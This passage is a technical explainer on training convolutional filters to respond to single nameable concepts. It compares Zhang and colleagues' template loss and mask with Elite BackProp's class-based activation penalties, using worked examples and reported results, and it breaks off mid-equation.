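# Training convolutional filters to respond to single concepts, and testing what they mean

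## What a convolutional filter is and why it often responds to several things

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network used mainly to recognise what is in an image. It takes in the image as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each class. The classes are the categories the network has to tell apart, such as "street" and "highway". Most of the layers are convolutional, and a convolutional layer typically holds hundreds of filters. A filter, sometimes called a kernel, is a small set of weights that responds strongly to some patterns and weakly or not at all to others.

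One way to study a filter in a trained network is to find the images to which it responds most strongly. Sometimes these images have something obvious in common, such as a wheel. Often they don't, and then telling a person that the network chose "highway" because filter 54 was active explains little. Several research groups have therefore tried to train networks in which each filter responds to one concept, meaning anything in an image that a person can name, such as an object, an object part, a material or a colour. One such method, Elite BackProp, developed by researchers at Fujitsu, adds a penalty during training that, for each class, discourages most filters from responding to it. In one version, the researchers choose in advance which filters may respond to each class. In the other, the penalty exempts the filters that have responded most to that class so far.

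### From filter to feature map

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest, has filters of 11 by 11 pixels in its first layer. A colour image has three values per pixel, so each of these filters has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. To apply a filter, the computer lays it over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products to get one number. It then shifts the filter a few pixels and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map, and its values are high wherever the patch of image matched the pattern in the weights.

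From the second layer on, filters slide over the whole stack of feature maps from the previous layer instead of over pixels. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. A 3 by 3 filter over a stack of M maps has 3 × 3 × M weights, so it can combine the responses of many earlier filters, including in ways that make no sense to a person. For example, if its weights are large and positive for a map that is high on fur and for another that is high on rubber, the filter will respond to either.

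The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to the sum, replacing every negative value with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. A feature map after ReLU therefore holds only zeros and positive numbers, and it can be zero everywhere when the filter does not respond to an image. Many networks then shrink the map by pooling, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

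Most of the methods in this field need one number per filter and image, the filter's activation. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, use the average over the feature map,

$$A = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{r,s} |F_{rs}|,$$

where $F$ is the map, $H$ its height and $W$ its width. The average hides something. Take two maps of four cells, one with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and one with 1, 1, 1, 1. Both have activation 1, although the first filter responded sharply in one place and the second weakly everywhere. The square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm), which some other authors use, would separate them, at 4 and 2.

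A cell in a late feature map depends on a large part of the image. The region that can affect it is called its receptive field. In the first layer, this is the patch under the filter. If two 3 by 3 layers follow one another and both filters move one cell at a time, a cell in the second layer depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the original input. Pooling and longer steps make the region grow much faster. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) points out that the receptive field in AlexNet's fifth layer covers most of an object that fills the frame. A high value there therefore shows roughly where something triggered the filter, but finding out what it was takes further work.

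### How training changes the weights

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.1 about 2.3. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out, from the output layer back to the first, how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. These slopes together are the gradient. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

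$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this with batch after batch of images.

Cross-entropy depends on the filters only through the final probabilities. If a filter responds to both the heads and the legs of cats, and both responses make "cat" more probable on pictures of cats, the gradient strengthens both. The loss has no term for whether a person could give one name to everything the filter responds to, which is the simplest explanation of why ordinary filters so often respond to several things. Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2022), in *Method of Training a Deep Neural Network to Classify Data*, the patent application behind Elite BackProp, list the practical consequences: a filter may fire on several object parts, the active region is often large, and many filters fire strongly on the same image.

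The remedy is to add such a term. If $R$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ a number that sets its strength, the total loss and its gradient become

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda R, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial w} + \lambda \frac{\partial R}{\partial w}.$$

Elite BackProp computes gradients with the ordinary algorithm and is "a variant of backpropagation" only because the quantities it carries backwards are different. Kasioumis and colleagues stress that their method leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the trained network runs in the same way as one trained without it. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) also add a loss for each filter and sum the two gradients at every cell of the feature map, but they change the forward pass as well.

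An activation penalty is a term $R$ that grows with the activations of chosen filters. Its gradient pushes those activations down, and the gradient of the classification loss opposes this wherever the response helps to identify the class. If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is zero, training is ordinary; if it is very large, training may suppress responses that the network needs. The penalty has no effect in cells where ReLU already gives zero, because a tiny change in the weights would leave the output at zero. The method needs only the class label of each training image, which is much of its appeal, since marking wheels or heads by hand is expensive.

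### Sparse, selective, local, or about one thing

When researchers call a filter interpretable they may have any of four properties in mind, and having one does not guarantee the others.

Activation sparsity means that only a few filters respond to any one image, so a typical filter is inactive on most images. A filter can be this sparse and still carry no information about the class. For example, a filter might respond only to patches of bright red, which appear in one image in fifty. If those patches are equally common in images of cats, cars and streets, the filter's response doesn't help tell these classes apart.

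Class selectivity is how much more a filter responds to one class than to the others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a problem with ordinary CNNs using a filter that fires on both the head and the legs of a cat. If that filter fired only on cats, it would be perfectly class-selective but would still respond to two object parts. Their loss therefore includes two separate requirements, that a filter be active on a single category and that it be active in a single place in each image.

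Even a filter that keeps to one place per image may respond to different things in different images. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, to legs in pictures of cows and to paws in pictures of cats. Someone who looked only at the cars would have labelled it "wheel" with some confidence. They suggest that there may be a common stimulus of which humans are not aware. (All three do tend to be where the object meets the ground, but that is a guess.)

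A filter responds to one concept if the same nameable thing activates it in every image where it fires. It doesn't have to be selective for one object class. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found wheel filters that responded to the wheels of both cars and bicycles. It also doesn't have to respond in only one small area, since a filter for grass should respond wherever there is grass, even if that is half the picture.

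Researchers disagree about whether class selectivity is desirable. Zhang and colleagues think a good filter represents a part that belongs to a single category, and they accept separate filters for the left eye and the right eye. Kasioumis and Inakoshi object that this leads to separate filters for dog tails, cat tails and bird tails, when a single filter for tails would do. Both sides want one concept per filter, but they disagree about what counts as one concept. The class labels that an activation penalty uses do not resolve this disagreement, because a label such as "cat" applies equally to the head, the legs and the sofa in the background.

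### How many ordinary filters respond to something nameable

Before 2016, the belief that CNN filters correspond to object parts rested largely on people looking at a few striking pictures. To count such filters, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the 256 filters in the fifth layer of an AlexNet that others had trained first on ImageNet and then to detect objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, an annotator looked at the ten pictures of that class with the highest activations, with the active areas highlighted and the rest darkened. The annotator judged whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten pictures and, if so, named it. This made 4,096 questions in all. Two expert annotators each took half of the classes, plus one class from the other's half. On the shared classes, they chose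 the same type of answer 79% of the time.

On average, 7% of the filters (18) responded systematically to a part of the object in question. Another 3% responded to background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% to something else, most often a colour or texture, but sometimes a piece of a part or several parts together. For 78% of the filters, the annotators could not identify anything.

These figures are averages over classes. A filter that counted as "nothing" for cats could still be a wheel detector for cars, so the study did not find that 78% of the filters were meaningless on every kind of image. But the test was generous in one way, because the annotators saw only the ten strongest responses per class. A second experiment in the same paper scored the filters more strictly, using photographs with boxes around 105 kinds of object part. A filter had to find the part throughout the collection,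 every false alarm counted against it, and a detection was correct only if it overlapped sufficiently with the marked box. To help the filters, the researchers adjusted the position and size of each detection and searched for the best combination of filters for each part, since one concept may be spread over many filters. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed a threshold that the researchers themselves call generous, whereas the annotators judged that 59 of the same parts had a filter.

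The filters that matter most to the network's decisions looked more meaningful. To find them, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's feature map to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. For an average class, only 9 of the 256 filters stood out. Switching off those nine together cut the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while switching off the other roughly 247 filters cut it by 28.8.

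| What the annotators identified | All 256 filters | Filters that stood out for the class |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Some other concept | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing | 78% | 18% |

The columns add up to less than 100%, probably because annotators could also answer "not sure". Earlier researchers may have formed a more favorable impression because the filters that attract notice are the influential ones. Still, more than half of the influential filters did not respond to a whole object part.

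The figures are ten years old and come from one layer of one early network. The 7% is evidence that ordinary training does not reliably produce filters with one nameable meaning, at least in a network of that generation. In the experiment with marked boxes, a deeper network called VGG16 did slightly better than AlexNet, and an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes did clearly worse. Kasioumis and colleagues tested Elite BackProp on VGG16, and partly on road scenes, so the 7% cannot serve as a baseline for their results.

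### Filters as the conditions of a rule

Much of the interest in single-concept filters comes from people who want to rewrite a network's decisions as logical rules. In the basic method, a researcher runs the training images through the network and records one activation per filter for each image. Each filter gets a threshold, and activations above it count as "on" and the rest as "off". A rule-learning program then searches the resulting table, which has a row for each image and a column for each filter, for conditions that predict the class.

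Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, count a filter as on when its response is above its own average over the training images, and they read the rules off a decision tree. A typical rule, from the Elite BackProp paper, is $A \wedge \neg B \wedge C \rightarrow \text{highway}$: if filters A and C, two of the rule's atoms, are on and the third, B, is off, the image shows a highway. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replace the filter numbers in rules with labels. One of their example rules assigns an image to class 2 if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, unless a listed exception applies. With labels, this rule classifies a room with a bathtub and no bed as a bathroom. As recently as 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* described the approach as a way to get readable rules out of a CNN, with Elite BackProp keeping the rule set small.

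Reducing each activation to on or off loses information. When Townsend and colleagues used a network to tell desert roads, driveways and forest roads apart, it classified 90.2% of the test images correctly. The 31 rules they extracted, which had 171 conditions in total, classified 81.6% correctly. Besides accuracy, researchers report fidelity, the share of images on which the rules give the same answer as the network. If the network and the rules both mistake a highway for a street, that image counts towards fidelity and against accuracy.

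Fidelity compares only the rules' answers with the network's, so the filters' labels don't affect it. Changing "bathtub" to "sofa" throughout would leave the figure the same. Townsend and colleagues labelled each filter by looking at the images that activated it most. They assumed one concept per filter, but noted that the true relation may be many-to-many. If filter 54 responds to white sinks as well as bathtubs, the bathroom rule can agree with the network on every image and still give a person the wrong reason for the answer.

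## Keeping a filter to one object part with templates

One way to prevent mixed filters is to decide in advance what a good filter's feature map should look like, and to penalise a filter during training when its maps look different. Zhang and colleagues presented a loss that does this at a computer-vision conference in 2018. The journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), adds experiments that show how much the loss itself contributes.

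The method assumes that an object part appears only once on an object, as a head does on an animal, and that a pattern repeated all over the animal's body is probably a texture. The feature map of a filter that detects heads should therefore have a single peak when the image shows the animal and no peak otherwise. Each filter is also meant to serve a single class, so the feature map of a filter for cat heads should stay near zero on pictures of dogs.

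### Templates and target classes

Take a feature map $x$ of $n$ by $n$ cells, after ReLU. A template is a grid of the same size that describes what the map should look like if the filter has found its part in one particular place. There is a positive template for every cell $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$, with the values

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{|i-\mu_1| + |j-\mu_2|}{n},\; -1\right).$$

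The numerator is the number of steps along rows and columns from cell $(i,j)$ to $\mu$. The constant $\tau$ sets the scale, and $\beta$ sets the width of the peak. Zhang and colleagues use $\tau = 0.5/n^2$ and $\beta = 4$. On a 14 by 14 map, the values are positive up to three steps from $\mu$, a diamond of 25 cells. They are negative from four steps on and reach their minimum of $-\tau$ at seven steps.

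There is also one negative template, with the value $-\tau$ in every cell, for images that do not contain the part. A 14 by 14 map thus has 196 positive templates and one negative one.

To compare a map with a template, the training program multiplies them cell by cell and adds up the products:

$$s(x,T) = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}.$$

Activity near $\mu$ raises this score and activity far from $\mu$ lowers it. If the templates had no negative values, a second peak far from $\mu$ would not lower the score.

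The program also assigns each filter to a class, choosing the one whose images activate the filter most on average, with activation summed over all cells of the map. The target is the positive template centred on the map's highest cell for images of that class, and the negative template for all other images. No one has to mark heads or legs in the images or choose which part a filter should learn.

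### The loss as mutual information

The next step turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(x|T) = \frac{e^{s(x,T)}}{Z_T}, \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x'} e^{s(x',T)}.$$

The sum in $Z_T$ runs over the filter's feature maps for all training images. So $p(x|T)$ is a share: of the total match between template $T$ and everything the filter has produced, it is the part that comes from this one image. The loss for filter $f$ is the negative mutual information between its feature maps and the templates,

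$$\text{Loss}_f = \sum_{T,\,x} p(T)\,p(x|T)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x|T)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the average of $p(x|T)$ over all templates, weighted by $p(T)$.

Mutual information measures how much the map reduces uncertainty about which template applies. If a filter gives the same map for every image, then $p(x|T)$ equals $p(x)$ for every template, so all the logarithms are zero and so is the mutual information. The loss is low when each map clearly belongs to one template.

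The factor $p(T)$ is a prior over templates. Zhang and colleagues give each positive template the probability $\alpha/n^2$ and the negative template $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$. Both expressions equal $1/(n^2+1)$, so all templates are equally probable, at 1 in 197 on a 14 by 14 map. The negative template's probability therefore depends only on the map size, not on how often the part is missing from an image. The prior also doesn't specify which filters should respond to which class, unlike the prior distribution in one version of Elite BackProp.

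Zhang and colleagues show that the loss splits into a constant and two uncertainties, both of which training reduces. The first is uncertainty, given the map, about whether the image belongs to the filter's class. The second is uncertainty about where the peak is.

Neither term compares the part a filter responds to in one image with the part it responds to in another. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper that reuses the loss, treats high mutual information as a sign that a filter represents the same part in different images. But a filter could have one sharp peak on the head in half of the cat pictures and one sharp peak on a paw in the other half. Each map would fit a positive template perfectly, so the loss would not penalize the inconsistency. The obstacle to such a filter is that a single set of weights has to produce both peaks, without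 responding to the head and the paw together when a picture shows both. Experiments are needed to show whether this is enough to keep a filter to one part.

### What the gradient does to a feature map

Training needs to know how the loss changes with each cell of the map. Zhang and colleagues treat $Z_T$ as a constant and, of the resulting sum over all templates, keep only the term for the target template $\hat T$. A training step then pushes each cell in proportion to

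$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx p(\hat T)\; p(x|\hat T)\; \log\frac{p(x|\hat T)}{p(x)}\; \hat t_{ij}.$$

The main text of both papers omits the gradient's minus sign, but the derivations in the appendices include it. The coefficient of $\hat t_{ij}$ is the same across the whole map. If it is positive, cells near the peak go up and cells far from it go down.

A 3 by 3 map is small enough to work through by hand. Let $\tau$ be 1 to keep the numbers round, and $\beta$ be 4. The template for the middle cell is then

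$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1 \\ -\tfrac13 & 1 & -\tfrac13 \\ -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

There are ten templates, each with a prior of 0.1. Suppose the filter belongs to the class "cat" and the training set has only three images. Images A and B show cats, and C shows a dog. Cells not listed in the table are zero.

| Map | Active cells | Target template | $p(x\vert\hat T)$ | $p(x)$ | Push |
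|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | middle 3 | middle | 0.98 | 0.27 | middle +0.125 |
| B | top left 2, bottom right 1 | top left | 0.87 | 0.21 | top left +0.122, bottom right −0.122 |
| C | top right 1 | negative | 0.79 | 0.52 | top right −0.033 |

For the first row, the scores of A, B and C with the middle template are 3, −3 and −1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 0.05 and 0.37, so A's share is 20.1/20.5 = 0.98. Averaged over all ten templates, A's share is only 0.27. The push on the middle cell is 0.1 × 0.98 × log(0.98/0.27) × 1, or about 0.125.

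So the single peak in A grows. In B, the higher peak grows and the lower one shrinks by the same amount, because it lies where the template is at its minimum. The response to the dog in C also shrinks. The program multiplies these adjustments by a small weight before adding them to the gradient of the classification loss.

The result for C depends on the size of the dog's peak. If the peak were 4 instead of 1, the map would fit the negative template worse than it fits the templates on average, so the logarithm would be negative and the push would be upwards, though only by 0.005. Taken literally, the formula pushes weak responses to the wrong class down and strong ones slightly up.

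Dropping the other templates also causes a problem. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that, after some training, the exponential of the score is far larger for the target template than for any other. This may hold for a positive target, but it cannot hold for the negative template, because no value in any template is lower than $-\tau$, so a map never scores higher with the negative template than with a positive one. Keeping all ten templates in the example changes the push on C from −0.033 to +0.034, since C matches the template for its own corner very well. The formula for mutual information contains no class labels, so the pressure to ignore dogs comes from the rule that selects the negative template as the target.

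### The mask in the forward pass

The loss affects only training. Zhang and colleagues also add a mask layer, which changes what the filter passes on to the next layer, both during training and afterwards. For each image it finds the highest cell $\hat\mu$ of the feature map, multiplies the map cell by cell with the template for $\hat\mu$ and replaces negative results with zero:

$$x^{\text{masked}}_{ij} = \max(x_{ij}\,t_{ij},\, 0).$$

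In the example, map B keeps the 2 in its top left corner and loses the 1 at the bottom right. On a 14 by 14 map, a response two steps from the peak keeps 43% of its strength relative to the peak, and anything four or more steps away disappears.

The mask never uses the negative template, because nobody knows the class of a new image in advance. Map C therefore passes through unchanged, and the later layers must handle the filter's response to the dog.

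Masking also complicates the evaluation, because any filter, however mixed, has a single compact region of activity after the mask. If a filter responds to a cat's head at strength 5 and to its paws at strength 4, the mask removes the response to the paws, and the filter looks like a head detector in the masked map. Zhang and colleagues note in the journal version that they evaluate and visualise filters after the mask, except in some of the later comparisons.

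### Tests on animal pictures

The experiments use three collections of animal photographs in which people had marked body parts: 30 classes from the ImageNet detection contest, 200 species of birds, and six animals from PASCAL VOC. Zhang and colleagues chose animals because animal bodies bend, which makes parts harder to locate.

They modified AlexNet and three versions of VGG (VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16). In each network they applied the loss and the mask to the last convolutional layer, then added another convolutional layer with the same loss and mask. Most weights came from networks that others had trained on ImageNet. They left out residual networks, in which connections that skip layers mix the patterns of different filters in one map.

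In most tests, a network had to distinguish images of one kind of animal, cropped to the animal, from all other images. The table gives average results for these single-class networks on the six PASCAL VOC animals. Part interpretability is, roughly, how often a filter's strongest region overlaps sufficiently with the part it matches best, so higher is better. Location instability is how much the distance between a filter's peak and a marked point, such as the head, varies between images, as a fraction of the image diagonal. Lower is better.

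| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, mask and loss | Location instability, ordinary | Instability, ordinary plus extra layer | Instability, mask only | Instability, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
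| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Part interpretability improved in every network, although VGG-S gained much less than the others and got slightly worse on sheep (0.287 to 0.251). Scores also rose when a network had to tell all six animals apart, for example from 0.723 to 0.897 for VGG-16 and from 0.435 to 0.601 for VGG-S.

Location instability fell on the other two collections as well. For VGG-16, it fell from 0.144 to 0.085 on the 30 ImageNet classes, or from about 46 to 27 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. On birds, it fell from 0.137 to 0.076, although the ordinary network with an extra layer already reached 0.097.

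### How much of this the loss explains

Adding the filter loss to the mask made almost no difference to location instability in the top layer, and for VGG-16 the result was slightly better without the loss.

The mask leaves the highest cell where it was, so this improvement is not simply an effect of measuring after the mask. Training with a mask seems to change what the filters learn, perhaps because the top layer receives maps that the previous mask has already reduced to one region. Part interpretability, by contrast, depends on the whole active region, which the mask trims directly. Zhang and colleagues give no part interpretability scores for networks with the mask alone, so their tables don't show how much of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 is due to the loss.

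The evidence that the loss helps is stronger in the lower of the two modified layers. For VGG-16 on the 30 ImageNet classes, instability in that layer was 0.142 in the ordinary network, 0.136 with the mask, and 0.118 with both the mask and the loss. On PASCAL VOC the figures were 0.139, 0.134 and 0.126. These reductions are smaller than those in the top layer, but most of each comes from the loss.

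The journal version also measures semantic purity, using the maps before masking. Semantic purity is the fraction of the filters' total activation that lies where the mask is positive, around the highest peak.

| Network | PASCAL VOC, mask only | PASCAL VOC, mask and loss | ImageNet animals, mask only | ImageNet animals, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.459 |
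| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 | 0.226 | 0.420 |
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 | 0.372 | 0.595 |

This is the clearest evidence that the loss works as intended, but the filters still fall short of the ideal. Even in the best case, about 40% of the activation lies away from the main peak, and in VGG-S nearly 60% does. The masked pictures in the two papers do not show this activation.

To measure class selectivity, Zhang and colleagues compared the filters' average peak responses to their own class and to other classes. In VGG-16 trained with separate yes-or-no outputs, the loss raised the own-class response from 40.5 to 948.9 and the other-class response from 12.9 to 81.5. The ratio of own-class to other-class response rose in all six networks they tested, but the other-class response fell in only one. The filters became more selective mainly by responding more strongly to their own class. That fits the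 weak and unreliable push in the dog example, although a general increase in activations could have other causes.

Location instability is also limited because it uses only the 100 images with the strongest responses for each marked point. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025), which deals with networks that find corresponding points on objects, reports that filters that seem to detect one pattern become inconsistent when their weaker responses are included. The paper did not test Zhang's filters, but a rule that treats a filter as "on" above some threshold uses many of these weaker responses.

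Zhang and colleagues also labelled filters by hand. In the cat network, 56% of the labelled filters responded to eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. In the bird network, 37% responded to the torso, 21% to the neck and 19% to the head. All the percentages are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that they labelled 52 filters per network, out of several hundred. They add that most filters may cover a region that has no name, such as the head and neck together or the place where the tail joins the torso. A rule that uses the word "neck" may therefore describe its filter only approximately.

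### Where accuracy fell and where it rose

Zhang and colleagues expected to lose some accuracy. In the single-class tests, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in all twelve combinations of network and collection. When a network had to choose between several animals, accuracy rose in every comparison. The table shows the results on PASCAL VOC, in per cent. The six-class figures are for networks that output one probability distribution over the animals.

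| Network | One class, ordinary | One class, mask and loss | Six classes, ordinary | Six classes, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.93 | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-M | 96.82 | 94.17 | 81.93 | 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 95.47 | 78.15 | 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 89.71 | 91.60 |

VGG-16 lost the most accuracy, 3.3 percentage points, which more than tripled its error rate from 1.3% to 4.6%. This is a considerable increase if the only benefit is that the filters are easier to describe.

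Zhang and colleagues suggest that the six-class networks improved because filters with clear meanings early in training made later learning easier. They may be right, but the modified networks also have an extra convolutional layer, and the multi-class tables include no ordinary network with that layer for comparison. Such a control exists for location instability, where the extra layer alone produced part of the improvement.

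They also report multi-class results for networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each animal, where accuracy is the average over all outputs. On the 30 ImageNet classes, VGG-M's accuracy rose from 96.73% to 97.99%. But a network that output "no" for every animal in every picture would score 29/30, or 96.67%. The ordinary network was barely better than that, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either network recognises animals.

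Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the peak response of a single filter could tell birds from random images. In VGG-16, the average filter was right 72.1% of the time in the ordinary network and 82.4% in the modified one. The modified networks were somewhat easier to fool with deliberate changes to an image. For VGG-M, the average size of the change needed to fool the network fell from 0.00302 to 0.00243, but the spread within each network was about 0.001, so the difference is suggestive at most. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of texture information.

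### Separate filters for cat heads and dog heads

Each filter is assigned to only one class, even when several classes share the part it detects. Suppose a filter responds to wheels, with an average total activation of 5.0 on cars and 4.9 on bicycles. The program assigns it to cars. From then on, the target for every bicycle image is the negative template, so the loss no longer supports the filter's response to bicycle wheels. If the network also needs to detect bicycle wheels, it has to use another filter.

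This reasoning is behind the objection about tails from Kasioumis and Inakoshi, who call the resulting filters redundant. Kasioumis and colleagues make the same point about road scenes. Trees appear beside forest roads, highways and streets, and a single tree filter would be enough for all three. With one filter per class, a rule extracted from the network needs three atoms instead of one to express a condition such as "there are trees".

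In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming that two categories do not share parts, because the eyes of dogs and the eyes of cats appear in different surroundings. This assumption has some merit. A late filter has a large receptive field, so one that responds to an eye can also respond to the fur and the shape of the face around it. A network needs such differences to tell cats from dogs, so a filter that responds to all eyes would be easier to name but less useful for this decision.

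The assumption is much less convincing for wheels or trees, and it also affects what a label means. If a filter responds only to the heads of cats, "head" is an incomplete description, because a response also indicates that the animal is a cat. The rule "if there is a cat head, the image shows a cat" is correct but explains little. In the conference paper, Zhang and colleagues list filters for parts shared by several categories as future work.

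Neither group has measured the duplication. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many filters in their multi-class networks detect the same part of different animals. Kasioumis and colleagues left the template method out of their experiments because, they said, it requires additional layers, while their own method works with existing ones. The argument that duplicates must arise is strong, because it follows directly from how the template method chooses targets, but it is unknown how many duplicates a trained network contains or how much they lengthen a set of rules.

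Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in the journal version. If every filter belongs to one class, a layer with 512 filters has about 85 for each of six animals, but only about one for every two classes in a task with 1,000. The layer then needs more filters, or accuracy will fall. They also state that the method suits neither textures nor the lower layers that mostly detect them, and that each image must contain a single object. Many everyday photographs, and nearly all street scenes, contain several.

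### Later work

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) applies the filter loss to the top convolutional layer, then builds decision trees on the resulting filters, so it relies on those filters matching real object parts and does not independently test whether they do.

The most direct criticism of the templates comes from Zhang's later collaborators, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021). In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, they point out that the method can represent only parts in "ball-like areas". A template with a compact peak suits an eye, but a filter for the sky or for a long, thin part would have to be active in cells where the template is negative. Their replacement compares filters with one another instead of using templates, and they also apply it to residual networks.

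Recent surveys still cover the method. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) groups it with approaches that add losses or structures to make feature maps interpretable, and describes the version by Shen and colleagues as relaxing the original method's assumptions about shape. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) treats interpretable filters as one of two main topics for image data. Neither survey retests the filters, and there seems to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026. The figures for part interpretability and location instability therefore come from the method's inventors, who used images of animals and networks that were already several years old when the journal version appeared.

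## Penalising filters by a prior distribution fixed in advance

The template method controls where in an image a filter may respond. Elite BackProp penalises a filter's response more or less depending on the class of the image, and doesn't restrict where the filter responds. In Algorithm I, which Kasioumis and Inakoshi call "Elite-BackProp with prior distribution", the user chooses the filters in advance. Algorithm II, the top-K version, exempts the K filters that have responded most to each class.

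### What each activation costs

The user of Algorithm I fills in a table with one row per class and one column per filter. The entry $p_{jc}$ is the probability that filter $j$ is active on an image of class $c$. Each entry defines its own yes-or-no (Bernoulli) distribution, so a row does not have to add up to one. If ten filters should always respond to a class, its row has a one in each of those ten columns.

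During training, the program passes each image through the network and records the activation $A_{ij}$ of every filter $j$ in the chosen layer on image $i$. It then looks up the row for the image's class $c_i$ and multiplies each activation by $1 - p_{jc_i}$. The sum over all filters and all $N$ images in the batch is the penalty:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} (1-p_{jc_i})\,A_{ij}.$$

A filter with probability 1 for the image's class adds nothing to the penalty, and a filter with probability 0 adds its full activation. Kasioumis and Inakoshi describe $\lambda$, the penalty's weight in the total loss, only as a small positive constant that the user chooses from experience or by trial. The user can also penalise several layers at once, each with its own $\lambda$.

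Suppose a layer has four filters, the task has two classes, and one image produces the activations 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Filter | Activation | $p$ for class 1 | Cost if the image is of class 1 | $p$ for class 2 | Cost if the image is of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
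| Total | | | 0.7 | | 2.4 |

For the same activations, the penalty is more than three times as large if the image is of class 2, and most of it comes from filter 1. The program uses the table only during training, so filter 1 will respond weakly to a new image of class 2 only if training has changed its weights enough.

### What the gradient pushes down

Because a filter's activation is an average over the $HW$ cells of its feature map $F$, the slope of the penalty at a single cell, for one image of class $c$, is

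$$\frac{\partial(\lambda R)}{\partial F_{rs}} = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\dfrac{1-p_{jc}}{HW} & \text{if } F_{rs} > 0,\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } F_{rs} = 0. \end{cases}$$

The size of $F_{rs}$ does not appear on the right-hand side. On a 7 by 7 map with $p = 0$, the slope is $\lambda/49$ in every active cell, so the penalty pushes a cell with the value 10 down as hard as a cell with the value 0.1.

This affects the shape of the response. The maps 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same average and receive the same penalty. But suppose each training step lowered every active cell by 0.5. After two steps the second map would be empty, while the first would still have a 3 in it. Real training can't move the cells independently, because they all share the filter's weights, but it should still tend to remove broad, faint responses before sharp ones. This may partly explain the small, compact active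 regions that Kasioumis and Inakoshi report. However, it applies only where the filter is penalised. On images of a class with $p = 1$ the slope is zero, so the filter can respond to half the picture without penalty.

The zero slope also means that the penalty never raises a favoured filter's activation. Kasioumis and Inakoshi write that the penalty makes the activations converge to the prior distribution, but the formula does not ensure this. If $p$ is 0.8, the filter is penalised at a fifth of the full weight, whether it is active on all images of the class or on one in ten. To make it active on 80% of them, the penalty would have to push its activation up whenever it was active less often. If every filter in a layer is inactive, the penalty is zero, whatever the table contains.

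Only the classification loss can raise a filter. In the network that Kasioumis and Inakoshi trained on road scenes, the last layer multiplies each filter's activation by a weight $w_{jc}$ and adds up the products to get a score for each class. With two classes and an image of class 1, the slope of the whole loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_j} = -(1-\hat y_1)(w_{j1}-w_{j2}) + \lambda(1-p_{j1}),$$

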